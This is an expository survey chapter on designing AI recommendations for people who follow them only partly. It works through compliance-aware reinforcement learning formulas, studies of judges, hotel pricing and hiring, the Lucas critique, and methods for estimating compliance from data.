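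To see how much adherence matters in less extreme cases, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulate a machine that wears out through eight conditions. If the operator always follows advice, the best policy is to wait in the first four conditions and repair from the fifth onwards. If the operator would never repair the machine unaided, recommending this policy can lose 13.34% of what the best advice would achieve, although the loss disappears once adherence reaches 88%. If the operator would repair the machine only after it breaks, the loss never exceeds about 4%. In a similar simulation of drug doses, the loss reached 6.52% under one of the assumptions about what people do unaided. The loss from a recommendation policy can therefore depend heavily on what people would do without it, so a designer needs to know this as well as the adherence rate.

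### Testing a formula for the best advice

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri give a different formula, as Theorem 3 of their paper on Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning. It tells the AI to choose the recommendation m that maximises

E[ ψ(m | a₀) Q*(s, m) + (1 − ψ(m | a₀)) Q*(s, a₀) ]

where a₀ is the action the person intended and ψ is the probability that they switch to the recommendation. For a single decision this gives the right answer, including the 4.4 and 6.8 above. But Q*, as noted earlier, assumes optimal actions from the next step onwards.

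The two-decision example shows the problem. Let x be the average value of what the person would do unaided at the first decision. With 50% compliance, the two calculations are:

| Recommendation | Value by the formula | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5x | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5x |
| Safe action | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5x | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5x |

The formula favours the risky action by 1.5, but the safe action is actually better by 1. If unaided people sometimes choose the risky action themselves, x is also lower than the formula assumes, but it is the same in both rows. The theorem also requires unaided people to take every action with some probability. Giving them a 1% chance of the right action at the second decision raises the risky action's value only from 5 to 5.05, so the ranking stays the same.

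The mistake is in the proof, which works backwards from the last decision. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri first assume that later recommendations are the best ones for people who comply imperfectly, but then use the value of following the optimal policy from the next step on, which those people won't do. Replacing Q* with the value under the best assisted policy, as in the Bellman equation above, corrects the formula. The original formula is still correct at the last decision, when people will follow all later advice, or when actions don't affect later situations.

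A second problem with the theorem is that McLaughlin and Sinchaisri assume people are at least as likely to accept a better action as a worse one. The best action then offers both the largest improvement and the highest chance of acceptance, so the formula can't rank any other recommendation above it. This rules out the case the theorem is meant to explain, in which a slightly worse action is better advice because more people accept it. The corrected formula doesn't need the assumption.

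### When to say nothing

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, silence has no special value. If the person always does the same thing in a given state, recommending that action has the same effect as saying nothing. With a fixed response function, silence helps only if every recommendation does harm or if messages have a cost. (Silence may also preserve people's engagement or skill, but then their responses are no longer fixed.)

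In Ma and colleagues' simulation of drivers, every recommendation can do harm. Their app must always recommend something. If drivers would hold their speed without advice, the loss from giving none would be 0.89. At 45% compliance, even the best of the five recommendations has a higher loss, 0.92, because some drivers react to it by doing something worse than holding their speed.

The other reason to send no recommendation is a penalty on each message, such as the β that Chen and colleagues impose. Suppose β = 1. If a recommendation would improve the outcome by 8 but only 5% of people would switch to it, the expected gain is 0.4, which is less than the penalty. The expected gain is also 0.4 if 80% would switch but the improvement is only 0.5. The AI should therefore send nothing to people who are unlikely to switch or who already do well.

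When a task has several steps, the AI has to compare speaking now with staying silent now, assuming the best advice afterwards in both cases. The earlier condition isn't enough to justify a message now, because it compares advising from now on with staying silent to the end. If advice would change nothing today but gain 5 tomorrow, the condition is met even though today's message is useless.

People may find it easier to set a limit on messages than a penalty for sending them. Chen and colleagues therefore also consider a limit of D messages per run of the task, on average. The two versions are closely related, because β acts as the penalty that keeps the AI within the limit.

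They tested the idea in their bird game, where one simulated player goes for stars and another avoids walls. The first part of the map has mostly stars, the second mostly walls and the third both. With β = 0.3, the AI gave the star-seeker almost no advice in the first part and the wall-avoider almost none in the second. It gave most of its advice where a player's habits were poorly suited to the map.

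### Learning while advising

So far the designer has known how people respond. Several algorithms learn this, or learn directly which advice works, and they start from very different amounts of knowledge:

| Algorithm | Source | Known in advance | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence-aware Q-learning | Faros and colleagues | What the person does unaided in each state | One adherence rate; the value of each action |
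| UCB-AD | Chen and colleagues | Environment, rewards and baseline policy | An adherence rate for each recommendation in each state |
| RFE-β | Chen and colleagues | Nothing about the person or environment | Where each recommendation leads and what it earns |
| Search of private records | Ma and colleagues | The loss from each action | The expected loss from each recommendation |

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of Q for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the estimated value of the next state. Faros and colleagues change how it values the next state:

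Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + λ ( θ̂ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + (1 − θ̂) Q(s′, π₀(s′)) ) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment, and θ̂ is the estimated adherence. Ordinary Q-learning is the special case θ̂ = 1. In the two-decision example without discounting, ordinary Q-learning would move the estimate for the risky action towards 10, whereas this version moves it towards 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

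The estimate θ̂ is the share of recommendations the person has followed so far. After n observations, it becomes (nθ̂ + 1)/(n + 1) if the person follows the next recommendation and nθ̂/(n + 1) if they don't. The AI should leave out cases where it recommended what the person would have done anyway, because agreement there isn't evidence of compliance.

Faros and colleagues state that the algorithm converges to the best advice with probability 1, as long as rewards are bounded and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. But their proof is for a different update, in which the person takes the same action in the current state and the next. The rule above still converges, by a standard argument. Averaging the two next-state values can't increase the largest error, and multiplying by λ then shrinks it.

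In simulations of a shop owner ordering stock and an operator maintaining a machine, the algorithm earned more than ordinary Q-learning or the unaided person when adherence was 70%. When adherence was below 50%, it did only slightly better than the unaided person. The simulations used a constant learning rate of 0.9, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply to them.

UCB-AD, by Chen and colleagues, is the optimistic algorithm from the previous section. For each recommendation m in each state s, its estimate of adherence is roughly

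θ̄(s, m) = min{ 1, θ̂(s, m) + C/√n }

where θ̂ is the observed share of people who took the advised action, n is the number of times the AI has given that advice, and C sets the margin for error. The AI finds the best advice for θ̄, uses it for one episode and updates the estimates. With high probability, its H²S²A/ε² bound limits how many episodes fall more than ε short of the best advice, but these episodes needn't all come at the start.

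The proof of this bound assumes that recommending an action never makes people less likely to take it. This assumption fails in an example where one action gives a reward of 1, another gives 0, and people choose each half the time without advice. Recommending the bad action makes 80% choose the good one, while recommending the good action has no effect. The AI could get an average reward of 0.8 by recommending the bad action. But UCB-AD starts by assuming that everyone would follow its recommendations, which makes recommending the bad action appear worthless. The algorithm never tries it, so the average reward stays at 0.5.

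RFE-β makes no such assumption. It first explores without trying to earn rewards, always giving the recommendation whose consequences are most uncertain. Its measure of uncertainty is

W(s, m) = min{ H, 16H²φ/n + (1 + 1/H) Σₛ′ p̂(s′ | s, m) maxₘ′ W(s′, m′) }

where H is the number of steps in an episode, p̂ is the estimated chance of each next state and φ is a confidence term. The part with n in it shrinks as the AI gives that recommendation more often. The sum adds the uncertainty about later steps. Once W is small enough at the starting state, the AI can calculate near-best advice for every message penalty β, or every budget D, from the same data.

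This flexibility can require much more exploration. The formal bound is on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms (the paper's informal version omits one factor of S). For a 20-step task, that is 8,000 times the bound for UCB-AD, ignoring constants. These are worst-case figures, but the exploration phase would be hard to justify with real patients or drivers, because they would receive advice chosen to help the AI learn.

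In the bird game, UCB-AD lost less reward when players followed 80% of the advice than when they followed 40%. After exploring with a budget of one message, RFE-β found near-best advice for budgets of two to five. A rival algorithm would have needed a new run for each budget. The players were programs that responded exactly as the model assumes, so these tests check the algorithms but can't show whether people respond that way.

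*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) includes partial adherence in a more realistic simulator. An AI recommends insulin doses and meals to people with diabetes, and a model of the patient determines which recommendations take effect. The simulator also penalises frequent interventions, much as β does. Eight algorithms that had learned to stay within safety limits often broke them when tested on new simulated patients. Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that predicts blood glucose and steers the AI away from dangerous recommendations. With two of the stronger algorithms, the time patients spent in the healthy range rose by 13–14%. The 72 test settings combine different algorithms, types of diabetes and age groups but don't vary adherence, so we can't tell how much of the original failure came from patients ignoring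 advice.

### Learning from privacy-protected records

The noise that Ma and colleagues add to people's responses makes learning harder, so their method has to correct for it. A trusted server stores past responses, grouped by recommendation, and the AI repeats four steps:

1. It picks the recommendation that might plausibly have the lowest expected loss, given what it has learned so far.
2. The server draws a batch of past responses to that recommendation, adds random noise to each and sends them.
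3. The AI rounds each noisy response to the nearest possible action and looks up a corrected loss for it.
4. It averages the corrected losses and updates its estimates.

The correction works because the AI knows how often the noise causes each kind of error, even though it doesn't know which records are wrong. Suppose there are only two actions, with losses of 0 and 1, and the noise makes the AI mistake each for the other 20% of the time. The AI replaces the loss of 0 with −1/3 and the loss of 1 with 4/3. The corrected loss then averages 0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0 when the true loss is 0, and 0.2 × (−1/3) + 0.8 × 4/3 = 1 when the true loss is 1.

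The averages are correct, but individual scores vary more, so the AI needs more data. If the noise causes mistakes 40% of the time, the scores become −2 and 3. They are three times as far apart as before, so the AI needs at least nine times as many records for the same precision.

Ma and colleagues prove that the final recommendation's excess loss shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the stored responses occur in the same proportions as real ones. They tested the method on the car-following task with 3.2 million synthetic records for each recommendation, using 100 rounds of 60 records. When compliance was low, the method had a lower loss than always recommending the best action. At 80% and 90% compliance, always recommending the best action is already optimal, so the method could not improve on it. At 80%, the two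 best recommendations were also hard to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one would increase the loss by only 0.003.

The privacy guarantee is a number, also written ε, that limits how much one record can affect what the AI receives. Apart from a very small allowance for failure, changing a record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. The comparison with recommending the best action used the weakest noise, with a standard deviation of 0.60 m/s². At 45% compliance, this gave an ε of 15.6, a factor of about 6 million, which provides almost no privacy protection. Raising the standard deviation to 0.70 reduced ε to 1.9, a factor of about 6, and raising it to 0.80 reduced ε to 0.45, a factor of about 1.6. Above 0.70, however, the loss from poor recommendations rose sharply.

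As with the repair methods, a known limit on non-compliance can make some records unnecessary. When at least 90% of drivers comply, the AI can use the losses alone to rule out every recommendation except accelerating at 0.5 m/s². At 80%, three of the five recommendations remain, and at 45% the AI can't rule out any of them.

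## Why people's responses change when the recommendation policy changes

The calculations so far kept the response function fixed while the designer compared recommendation policies. When responses are endogenous, that function changes with the policy. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore write D_f(r) for the decision a manager would make on seeing recommendation r from recommendation policy f. The same manager, looking at the same applicant, might hire on seeing "hire" from one policy and reject on seeing "hire" from another.

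The response function h describes how often D_f(r) takes each value, so h depends on f too. McLaughlin and Spiess also let f include the interface, the company's explanation of the software and the manager's experience with it.

This makes the designer's task much larger. Suppose there are five types of applicant and three possible outputs, including no recommendation. If the response is fixed, the designer has to learn how managers respond to 15 combinations of type and output. If it depends on the whole rule, managers may respond differently to each of the 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. The designer can't test them all, and so needs some idea of why responses change.

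### The meaning of "hire" under two rules

Suppose half of all applicants are good. Rule A recommends hiring 20% of applicants, of whom 90% are good. Rule B recommends hiring 90%, of whom 54% are good. Hiring costs half of what a good worker is worth, so a manager should hire anyone who is at least 50% likely to be good.

One manager has interviewed an applicant and come away with evidence of three to one against, which on its own means a 25% chance that the applicant is good. Bayes' rule combines this with the recommendation by multiplying odds:

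- Under rule A, "hire" carries odds of 90 to 10, or nine to one in favour. Dividing by three leaves three to one in favour, or 75%, so the manager hires.
- Under rule B, "hire" carries odds of 54 to 46, or about 1.17 to one. Dividing by three leaves 0.39 to one, or about 28%, so the manager rejects the applicant.

The calculation assumes that, among good applicants and among bad ones, the interview result is unrelated to the software's recommendation.

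"Don't hire" changes in the other direction. Of the applicants that rule A recommends rejecting, 40% are good, so a manager whose own evidence is three to one in favour of an applicant puts the chance that the applicant is good at 67% and hires. Of the applicants that rule B recommends rejecting, only 14% are good, so the same manager puts the chance at 33% and follows the advice.

Now suppose a company measures responses under rule A and uses them to forecast what rule B would do. Every interview produces evidence of three to one, in favour for 75% of good applicants and 25% of bad ones. Under rule A, managers hire everyone the software recommends and go by the interview for the rest. If the company assumes that they would do the same under rule B, it gets the third row of this table, for 2,000 applicants:

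| | Good hires | Bad hires | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 750 | 250 | 500 |
| Rule A | 840 | 280 | 560 |
| Rule B, forecast from responses to A | 993 | 871 | 122 |
| Rule B, actual | 729 | 207 | 522 |

The forecast has twice as many hires as the company would actually make. It also makes rule B look far worse than using no software, when rule B is slightly better.

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation never pushes people away from the recommended action, but they limit this assumption to sensible rules for the same reason. If software recommended hiring only bad applicants, a manager who knew this would do the opposite. If it made recommendations only about bad applicants, the manager could infer from either "hire" or "don't hire" that the applicant was bad, and the lack of a recommendation would be a good sign.

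Managers can adjust only to a change they know about. If the company switches from A to B without telling them, they will go on treating "hire" as nine to one in favour. The forecast is then correct, and the switch does serious damage until managers notice how many of their new hires are bad. (How trust builds or fades with repeated use is a subject of its own.)

Many people never know the rule. Ke, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Learning from a Black Box*, point out that someone who doesn't know how a system generates its advice lacks the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. They derive an alternative from axioms about sensible learning, in which the person translates the recommendation into a belief that would justify it, then averages that belief with their own, weighting it by their trust. If "hire" translates to 90% and the weight is one half, the manager who started at 25% moves to 57.5%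 and hires, whichever rule produced the advice.

Under this kind of averaging, the order of advice matters. Suppose a manager starts at 50%, gives each recommendation a weight of one half, and translates "hire" to 90% and "don't hire" to 10%. If the manager hears "hire" from one system and then "don't hire" from another, their estimate moves to 70% and then 40%. In the reverse order, it moves to 30% and then 60%. The order would not matter if the manager used Bayes' rule and the advice were independent.

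### Less checking when the AI is usually right

People may also decide how carefully to check advice based on how often it is wrong, and this error rate is again a property of the whole policy. In the earlier example from *Who Should Do What?*, a reviewer stopped checking altogether once the AI's error rate fell far enough. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) model a worker whose effort falls gradually and ask what it would cost to prevent the decline.

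In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost of c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). The final answer is therefore wrong with probability p(1 − q(e)). For example, suppose q(e) = e, c(e) = e²/2, and the company pays R for each correct answer. The marginal benefit of effort is then Rp and its marginal cost is e, so the worker chooses e = Rp, up to the maximum of 1.

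With R = 5, the worker puts in full effort when the AI errs 20% of the time, and no errors remain in the final answers. If the company lowers the AI's error rate to 10%, effort drops to 0.5 and 5% of final answers are wrong. At an error rate of 1%, effort is only 0.05, so the worker catches almost none of the AI's errors and 0.95% of final answers are wrong. A response function fitted at the 10% error rate would hold effort at 0.5 and predict that only 0.5% are wrong.

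The company would have to raise R from 5 to 50 to keep effort at 0.5 as the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. Yin and colleagues prove that, for workers who care only about average pay, any payment that rises linearly with accuracy must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. This extends a result by Bastani and Cachon. More complicated payments based on accuracy might grow more slowly, but they must still grow without limit as errors become rarer.

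The proposed remedy is for the company to deliberately show a wrong AI answer in a share ρ of tasks and pay a bonus b to workers who correct it. In the simple case, workers then exert an effort of ρb, however accurate the AI is. Planting errors in 5% of tasks with a bonus of 10 keeps effort at 0.5, and the bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per task. The company needs to know the correct answers to those tasks beforehand. It also gives the wrong answers purely to change how people treat the rest of the advice, which would make no sense under the automation benchmark.

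All of this assumes that workers know the AI's error rate and weigh advantages and disadvantages exactly. The general tendency doesn't depend on such precision, and experimenters have found that people put in less effort when they check facts with AI help.

### Advice that is costly to overrule

A recommendation can also change what people are willing to risk. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who faces an extra personal penalty for being wrong after overruling the advice.

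If a wrongful detention and a harmful release each carry a loss of 1, a judge making a pretrial decision should release any defendant whose risk of offending or failing to appear is at most 50%. But a harmful release may carry an extra loss of Δ for the judge if the software recommended detention. After that recommendation, the judge would release only defendants whose risk is at most 1/(2 + Δ). With Δ = 2, the limit is 25%. The judge may therefore detain someone with a 35% risk, even after taking the software's information into account and concluding that release would be better for everyone else.

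The extra cost could come from institutions. A doctor who departs from a recommended procedure may find a malpractice suit harder to defend, and a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the software approved it. It could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, if people measure losses from the recommended action. McLaughlin and Spiess expect the cost to be larger for some errors than for others, because nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well.

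This penalty for overruling the software can make judges do worse with any recommendation than with none. Suppose a judge's own information puts the risk at 30% in half of cases and 70% in the other half, so the judge is right 70% of the time unaided. Suppose also that the software's recommendations carry no useful information. If overruling them in either direction adds a penalty of 2, the judge releases at any risk up to 75% when the software recommends release, but only up to 25% when it recommends detention. The judge then always follows the software and is right half the time.

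In a less extreme example from the same paper, the response depends on both the rule and the extra cost. The judge and the software each see a number between 0 and 1, drawn independently and evenly from that range. Release turns out badly whenever the two numbers add up to at least 1. The software recommends detention when its own number is above a cut-off m. After that recommendation, the judge releases only if their own number is at most (1 − m)/(2 + Δ). The limits are:

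| Cut-off for recommending detention | No extra cost | Extra cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Down a column, "detain" recommendations become rarer and more informative, so the judge needs stronger evidence to overrule one. Across a row, they stay equally informative, but the judge is more afraid of being wrong. If judges start to overrule "detain" less often, either change could be the reason, and only greater fear is necessarily bad.

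Without advice, the judge in this example gets 25% of decisions wrong. With a cut-off of 0.5, advice reduces this to 12.5% if there is no extra penalty and 14.1% if the penalty is 2. The designer can limit the harm by recommending detention less often, but even the best cut-off (0.56) only lowers the rate to 13.9%. Having the software give no recommendation in borderline cases reduces errors much further, to 8.9% if the judge faces no extra penalty in those cases.

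Silence had no special value when responses were fixed. Here, the judge can infer from it that the software's risk estimate is middling, and remains free to use their own information. The inference accounts for most of the gain, since adding silence would still reduce errors from 12.5% to 8.3% if the judge faced no extra penalty for going against a recommendation.

Evidence from bail courts fits the idea that advice protects people from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to the recommendation itself rather than the prediction behind it, and finds the results consistent with judges facing milder consequences for mistakes when the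 algorithm had recommended the same decision.

The consequences of overruling a recommendation may also change while the software stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. This is weaker evidence about how judges respond to advice, because they may become harsher before elections whatever the software recommends.

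People's responses also depend on how the AI's help is presented. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) randomly varied how people received AI help with predicting diabetes. Some saw the recommendation and the AI's confidence at once, some saw the recommendation only after deciding for themselves, and some saw only which patient details were important to the AI's prediction. The paper models each person's unaided judgement as a weighted sum of the patient's details, and the AI's help as a shift in the weights, with a different shift for each form of help. Delayed recommendations have two shifts, one for when the recommendation agrees with the person's own decision and one for when it contradicts it. This model predicted decisions better than the alternatives tested. But a designer can't use a shift measured for one form of help to predict how people would respond to another.

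### Advice to a crowd

When many people follow the same advice, its value can change. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a main road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a shortcut, which takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 20 drivers on it. Without an app, 100 drivers use the shortcut and it takes 15 minutes. A trial of the app on a handful of drivers would show that "take the shortcut" saves them about 15 minutes each. If all 1,000 drivers then get that advice and follow it, the shortcut takes 60 minutes. The shortcut stops being faster than the main road at 400 drivers, and the total time for everyone is lowest at 200, so the app should send only about 100 more drivers there. Drivers delayed by following the advice may also start ignoring the app, which changes the response function too. McLaughlin and Spiess's model excludes such effects because it assumes that the outcome of each case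 depends only on the decision in that case.

### Price recommendations in nine hotels

In these examples, people respond to a rule that the designer has already chosen. The designer may also choose the rule with people's responses in mind, and people may expect this. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, study this in nine hotels, eight in resorts and one in a city, that buy price recommendations from the same company. The hotels have about 50 rooms each, and their managers spend only a small part of the week on prices. The data cover about 14 months and nearly 6 million daily observations of prices and recommendations.

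A manager who logs in sees the current and recommended price of each room for each arrival date. Copying the recommendation takes one click, while setting a different price means opening another screen and typing it in. The company charges a fixed fee, but it advertises how much its clients' revenue rises, so it wants the hotels to do well.

The main analysis uses the 2 million observations where the price started out equal to the recommendation. On average, the algorithm changed its recommendation every 7 days, but managers changed the price only every 35 days. On a given day, the chance that a manager updated a price was below 1% if the recommendation hadn't changed since the last update and above 11% if it had changed by more than 10%. Managers copied the recommendation exactly in 84% of updates, and in 95% when the recommended change was at least 10%.

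Across all updates, including those where managers copied the recommendation, managers moved prices by 0.97% on average for each 1% change in the recommendation. But when they set prices by hand, they moved them by only 0.72%. Garcia and colleagues conclude that managers think the recommendations are exaggerated.

The proposed explanation is that managers have to put time and attention into changing a price, while the algorithm can change a recommendation without any effort. The company would therefore like prices to be updated more often than managers find worthwhile. Since managers are more likely to act on a large recommended change, the company has a reason to exaggerate its recommendations.

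The formal model treats the best price change as the sum of three independent parts, x, y and z. The algorithm knows x and recommends x multiplied by an exaggeration factor. The manager sees the recommendation and then proceeds in steps:

1. The manager either keeps the old price or pays a cost to think about it, which reveals y.
2. Having learned y, the manager either copies the recommendation or pays a further cost to learn z.
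3. A manager who has learned z sets the price by hand, using y, z and a corrected version of the recommendation.

Profit falls with the square of the distance from the best price. In equilibrium, managers know the exaggeration factor and correct for it, and the company can't gain by changing it. More exaggeration would prompt more updates, but managers who copied the recommendation would make larger mistakes.

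The estimated factor is 1.2, so the algorithm recommends a 12% increase when its information supports 10%. Dividing 1 by 0.72 would give a factor of 1.39. The model's estimate is lower because managers tend to set prices by hand when their own information contradicts the recommendation, which would keep the 0.72 low even without much exaggeration. The estimates for individual hotels range from about 1.08 to 1.67, although the paper's introduction gives 1.05 to 1.5.

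Garcia and colleagues then use the model to estimate what would happen if the algorithm set prices itself. The current arrangement prevents only 1–3% of the profit loss that hotels would suffer if they never changed prices, even before counting the managers' time. Automation would prevent 4–36% of that loss, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the improvement would come from changing prices more often, 10% from ending the exaggeration and 10% from saving the managers' effort.

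The 4–36% is also the estimated share of the variation in the best price that the algorithm accounts for, because an automated system would use all of x and none of y or z. At the hotel where automation gains least, the manager could find out nearly everything that matters for the price but rarely has time to.

The 0.72 and the rates at which managers updated or copied prices come straight from the data, but the factor of 1.2 and the gains from automation depend on the equilibrium model. Garcia and colleagues couldn't inspect the algorithm and never observed the best price. Managers who only partly trusted the recommendation could also have given it a weight of 0.72, much as in Ke and colleagues' averaging rule, even if it wasn't exaggerated. Garcia and colleagues reply that the alternative models they considered don't fit the other patterns, such as the more frequent copying of large changes.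 They also found similar but somewhat smaller exaggeration when they no longer required the exaggeration to be the company's best choice. That estimate depends less on the company's strategy, but it still assumes that managers know the exaggeration factor and correct for it. The finding that managers update prices too rarely seems safer than the exact size of the exaggeration or of the gain from automation.

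### The Lucas critique

Suppose the company stopped exaggerating. Managers who had learned to correct for a factor of 1.2 would read an honest recommendation of 10% as about 8.3%, and would underreact until they found out about the change. An analyst with only the old data could not predict this underreaction.

The economist Robert Lucas made the same kind of argument about economic policy in 1976. Forecasters had fitted statistical relationships to past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that these relationships partly reflected people's decisions, which would change along with the policy. The usual example is the Phillips curve, the finding that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. This seemed to mean a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once people expected the higher inflation, they would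 allow for it in their wages and prices, and the old relationship would no longer hold.

A response function fitted under one recommendation policy is open to the same objection. One answer is to model what the new policy doesn't change and calculate the response from that. In the hiring example, the accuracy of interviews and the cost of a bad hire stay the same, and they are enough to calculate how managers respond to rule B. The hotel model does the same with the costs of changing a price. The accuracy of the forecast then depends on the theory of behaviour behind it, and a manager who doesn't use Bayes' rule won't do what the hiring calculation predicts.

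The other answer is to assume that people respond to each recommendation the same way under every rule. McLaughlin and Spiess call this invariance. If it holds, a designer can try several rules, see which recommendation worked best for each type of applicant, and combine those recommendations into a new rule.

They did this with data from an online hiring game, and the combined rule turned out to be one they had already tested. Participants made the right decision 78.8% of the time with this rule and 81.6% of the time with another tested rule. Under invariance, the combined rule should have done at least as well as every rule that went into it, apart from chance. Chance may explain the difference, since the comparison for each type of applicant uses only part of the data, but the result is still a reason to test a combined rule before relying on it.

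The assumption that people's responses stay the same is more plausible when the policy changes only a little. If rule A were changed slightly, so that it recommended 22% of applicants and 88% of those were good, a "hire" recommendation would still mean odds of more than seven to one that the applicant was good. The manager whose own evidence was three to one against the applicant would still hire. Moving to rule B, however, completely changes what the recommendation means.

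When only the advice changes, the effects of each action usually stay the same, so the designer can normally keep the estimates of those effects but has to reconsider the response function.

Crowding is one exception, because the time a driver needs for the shortcut depends on how many others the app sends there. The designer can deal with this by making the number of drivers on each road part of the state, since the shortcut takes 30 minutes with 400 drivers on it under any policy. Another exception is when the advice affects outcomes directly, which violates the exclusion restriction. Other people may also adapt. Applicants might rewrite their CVs to suit the software, and Garcia and colleagues note that automated pricing at one hotel could affect what its rivals do.

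Private information can make the dynamics seem to change when they haven't. Once the redesigned screen led technicians to use method a on bad jobs as well as good ones, the method's average payoff in the company's records would fall from 13 to about 10.8, even though it worked exactly as before on every job.

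## What data can reveal about people's responses

A designer planning new advice needs to estimate how people respond to recommendations and what each action leads to. What the records can show about either depends on how the AI chose its recommendations and whether people had private information.

### Random advice and no private information

Suppose a company shows people an AI's advice in a random half of cases and withholds it in the rest. People choose between three actions, a, b and c, and know nothing about a case that the AI doesn't. Without advice, 50% choose a, 30% choose b and 20% choose c. When the AI's advice is to choose c, 30% choose a, 27% choose b and 43% choose c.

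In the model that McLaughlin and Sinchaisri use, a person who gets a recommendation either switches to it or does what they intended anyway. The only people who choose a after being told to choose c are therefore those who intended a and didn't switch:

P(a | advised c) = π₀(a) × (1 − ψ(c | a))

Rearranging gives the compliance of people who intended a:

ψ(c | a) = 1 − P(a | advised c) / π₀(a)

Compliance is 1 − 30/50 = 40% among those who would have chosen a, and 1 − 27/30 = 10% among those who would have chosen b. Out of every 100 people, 20 switch from a and 3 from b, which raises the share choosing c from 20% to 43%. The advice therefore caused only 23 points of the 43% agreement. The formula works for every action except the recommended one, since people who would have chosen c choose it either way.

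The data can contradict this model. If more than 50% of people chose a after a recommendation of c, by more than chance could explain, compliance would be negative. But data that fit the model don't prove it. Suppose that, of the 50 people who intended a, 10 switched to c and another 10 compromised on b, while 13 of the 30 who intended b switched to c. The shares would again be 30%, 27% and 43%, but compliance would be 20% in the first group and 43% in the second. A designer using the formula would be wrong about which group is easier to persuade.

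The estimates can also be imprecise. With 1,000 people in each half of the trial, the standard error is about 3 points for the 40% estimate and 6 points for the 10% estimate, so the company couldn't be sure that anyone who intended b had switched. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri propose fitting a statistical curve to compliance, which lets the designer combine data from similar situations.

Their method needs some cases without advice, and they suggest getting these from experiments, gradual rollouts or system downtime. Only an experiment guarantees that the cases with and without advice are comparable. If the system tends to fail on busy days, for example, people will be more rushed in the cases without advice.

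Even in an experiment, a person who gets no advice on one case may decide it differently because they had advice on earlier cases. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes. They propose giving some people advice throughout, giving others none, and starting or stopping it at random times for the rest. Comparing people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it shows whether past advice changes unaided decisions.

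### Asking for a decision first

Another way to measure compliance is to have each person make an initial choice, see the advice and then choose again. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) distinguishes the "agreement percentage", how often the final decision matches the advice, from the "switch percentage", how often people change their initial decision to match it. In the example, 43% agree with the advice, and 23 of the 80 people (29%) who started with a different choice switch to it. Recording both choices would also show whether anyone had moved from a to b, which the overall shares can't. But when the first choice already matches the advice, the records can't show whether the person relied on it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out.

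Asking people to decide before they see advice may also change how they respond to it, because they may defend the answer they have already given. The diabetes experiment by Li, Lu and Yin needed separate estimates for advice shown after an initial decision. A company that plans to show advice immediately should therefore measure compliance by withholding advice at random.

### Recommendations as instruments

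When people have private information, the compliance formula still measures how many of them switch, but not whether switching helps. Suppose treating a patient has a value of 5 in 60% of cases and −5 in the other 40%, while not treating always has a value of 0. The AI can't tell the cases apart, and treatment has an average value of 1, so the automation benchmark is to treat everyone.

A doctor who can tell the cases apart treats only the good ones and achieves an average payoff of 3. Advising this doctor to treat can only do harm, because it can change decisions only in the bad cases. If the doctor follows the advice in a quarter of the bad cases, the share of patients treated rises from 60% to 70% and the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5. A designer who multiplied the 10-point rise by the average gain from treatment, which is 1, would have predicted that the payoff would rise by 0.1.

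The effect of treatment matters only in the cases where advice changes the decision. Economists estimate such effects with an *instrument*, something that influences which treatment people get but affects outcomes in no other way. McLaughlin and Spiess treat the recommendation as an instrument. If the AI randomly recommends treatment in some cases and makes no recommendation in the rest, the recommendation lowers the average payoff by 0.5 and raises the share treated by 0.1. Dividing the change in payoff by the change in the share treated gives −5, the effect of treatment in the cases where the recommendation changed the decision.

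The division relies on the exclusion restriction. If reading the advice also made the doctor rush, part of the 0.5 would come from rushing.

It also relies on monotonicity, the assumption that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the recommended action. McLaughlin and Spiess show what this rules out by listing every possible response. There are two decisions and three messages (treat, don't treat and no recommendation), so a person can respond in eight ways, which fall into four types:

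| Type | Response |
|---|---|
| Ignore | Makes the same decision whatever the message |
| Comply | Follows either recommendation |
| Defy | Does the opposite of either recommendation |
| Change | Makes one decision after either recommendation and the other after none |

Monotonicity rules out the last two types. The remaining responses depend only on what the person does without a recommendation and whether they comply.

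Suppose that advice to treat leads the doctor to start treating 15% of patients, all bad cases, and, through defiance, to stop treating 5%, all good cases. The average payoff falls by 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, while the share treated still rises by 0.1. Dividing the change in payoff by the change in the share treated now gives −10, although treatment never lowers the payoff by more than 5.

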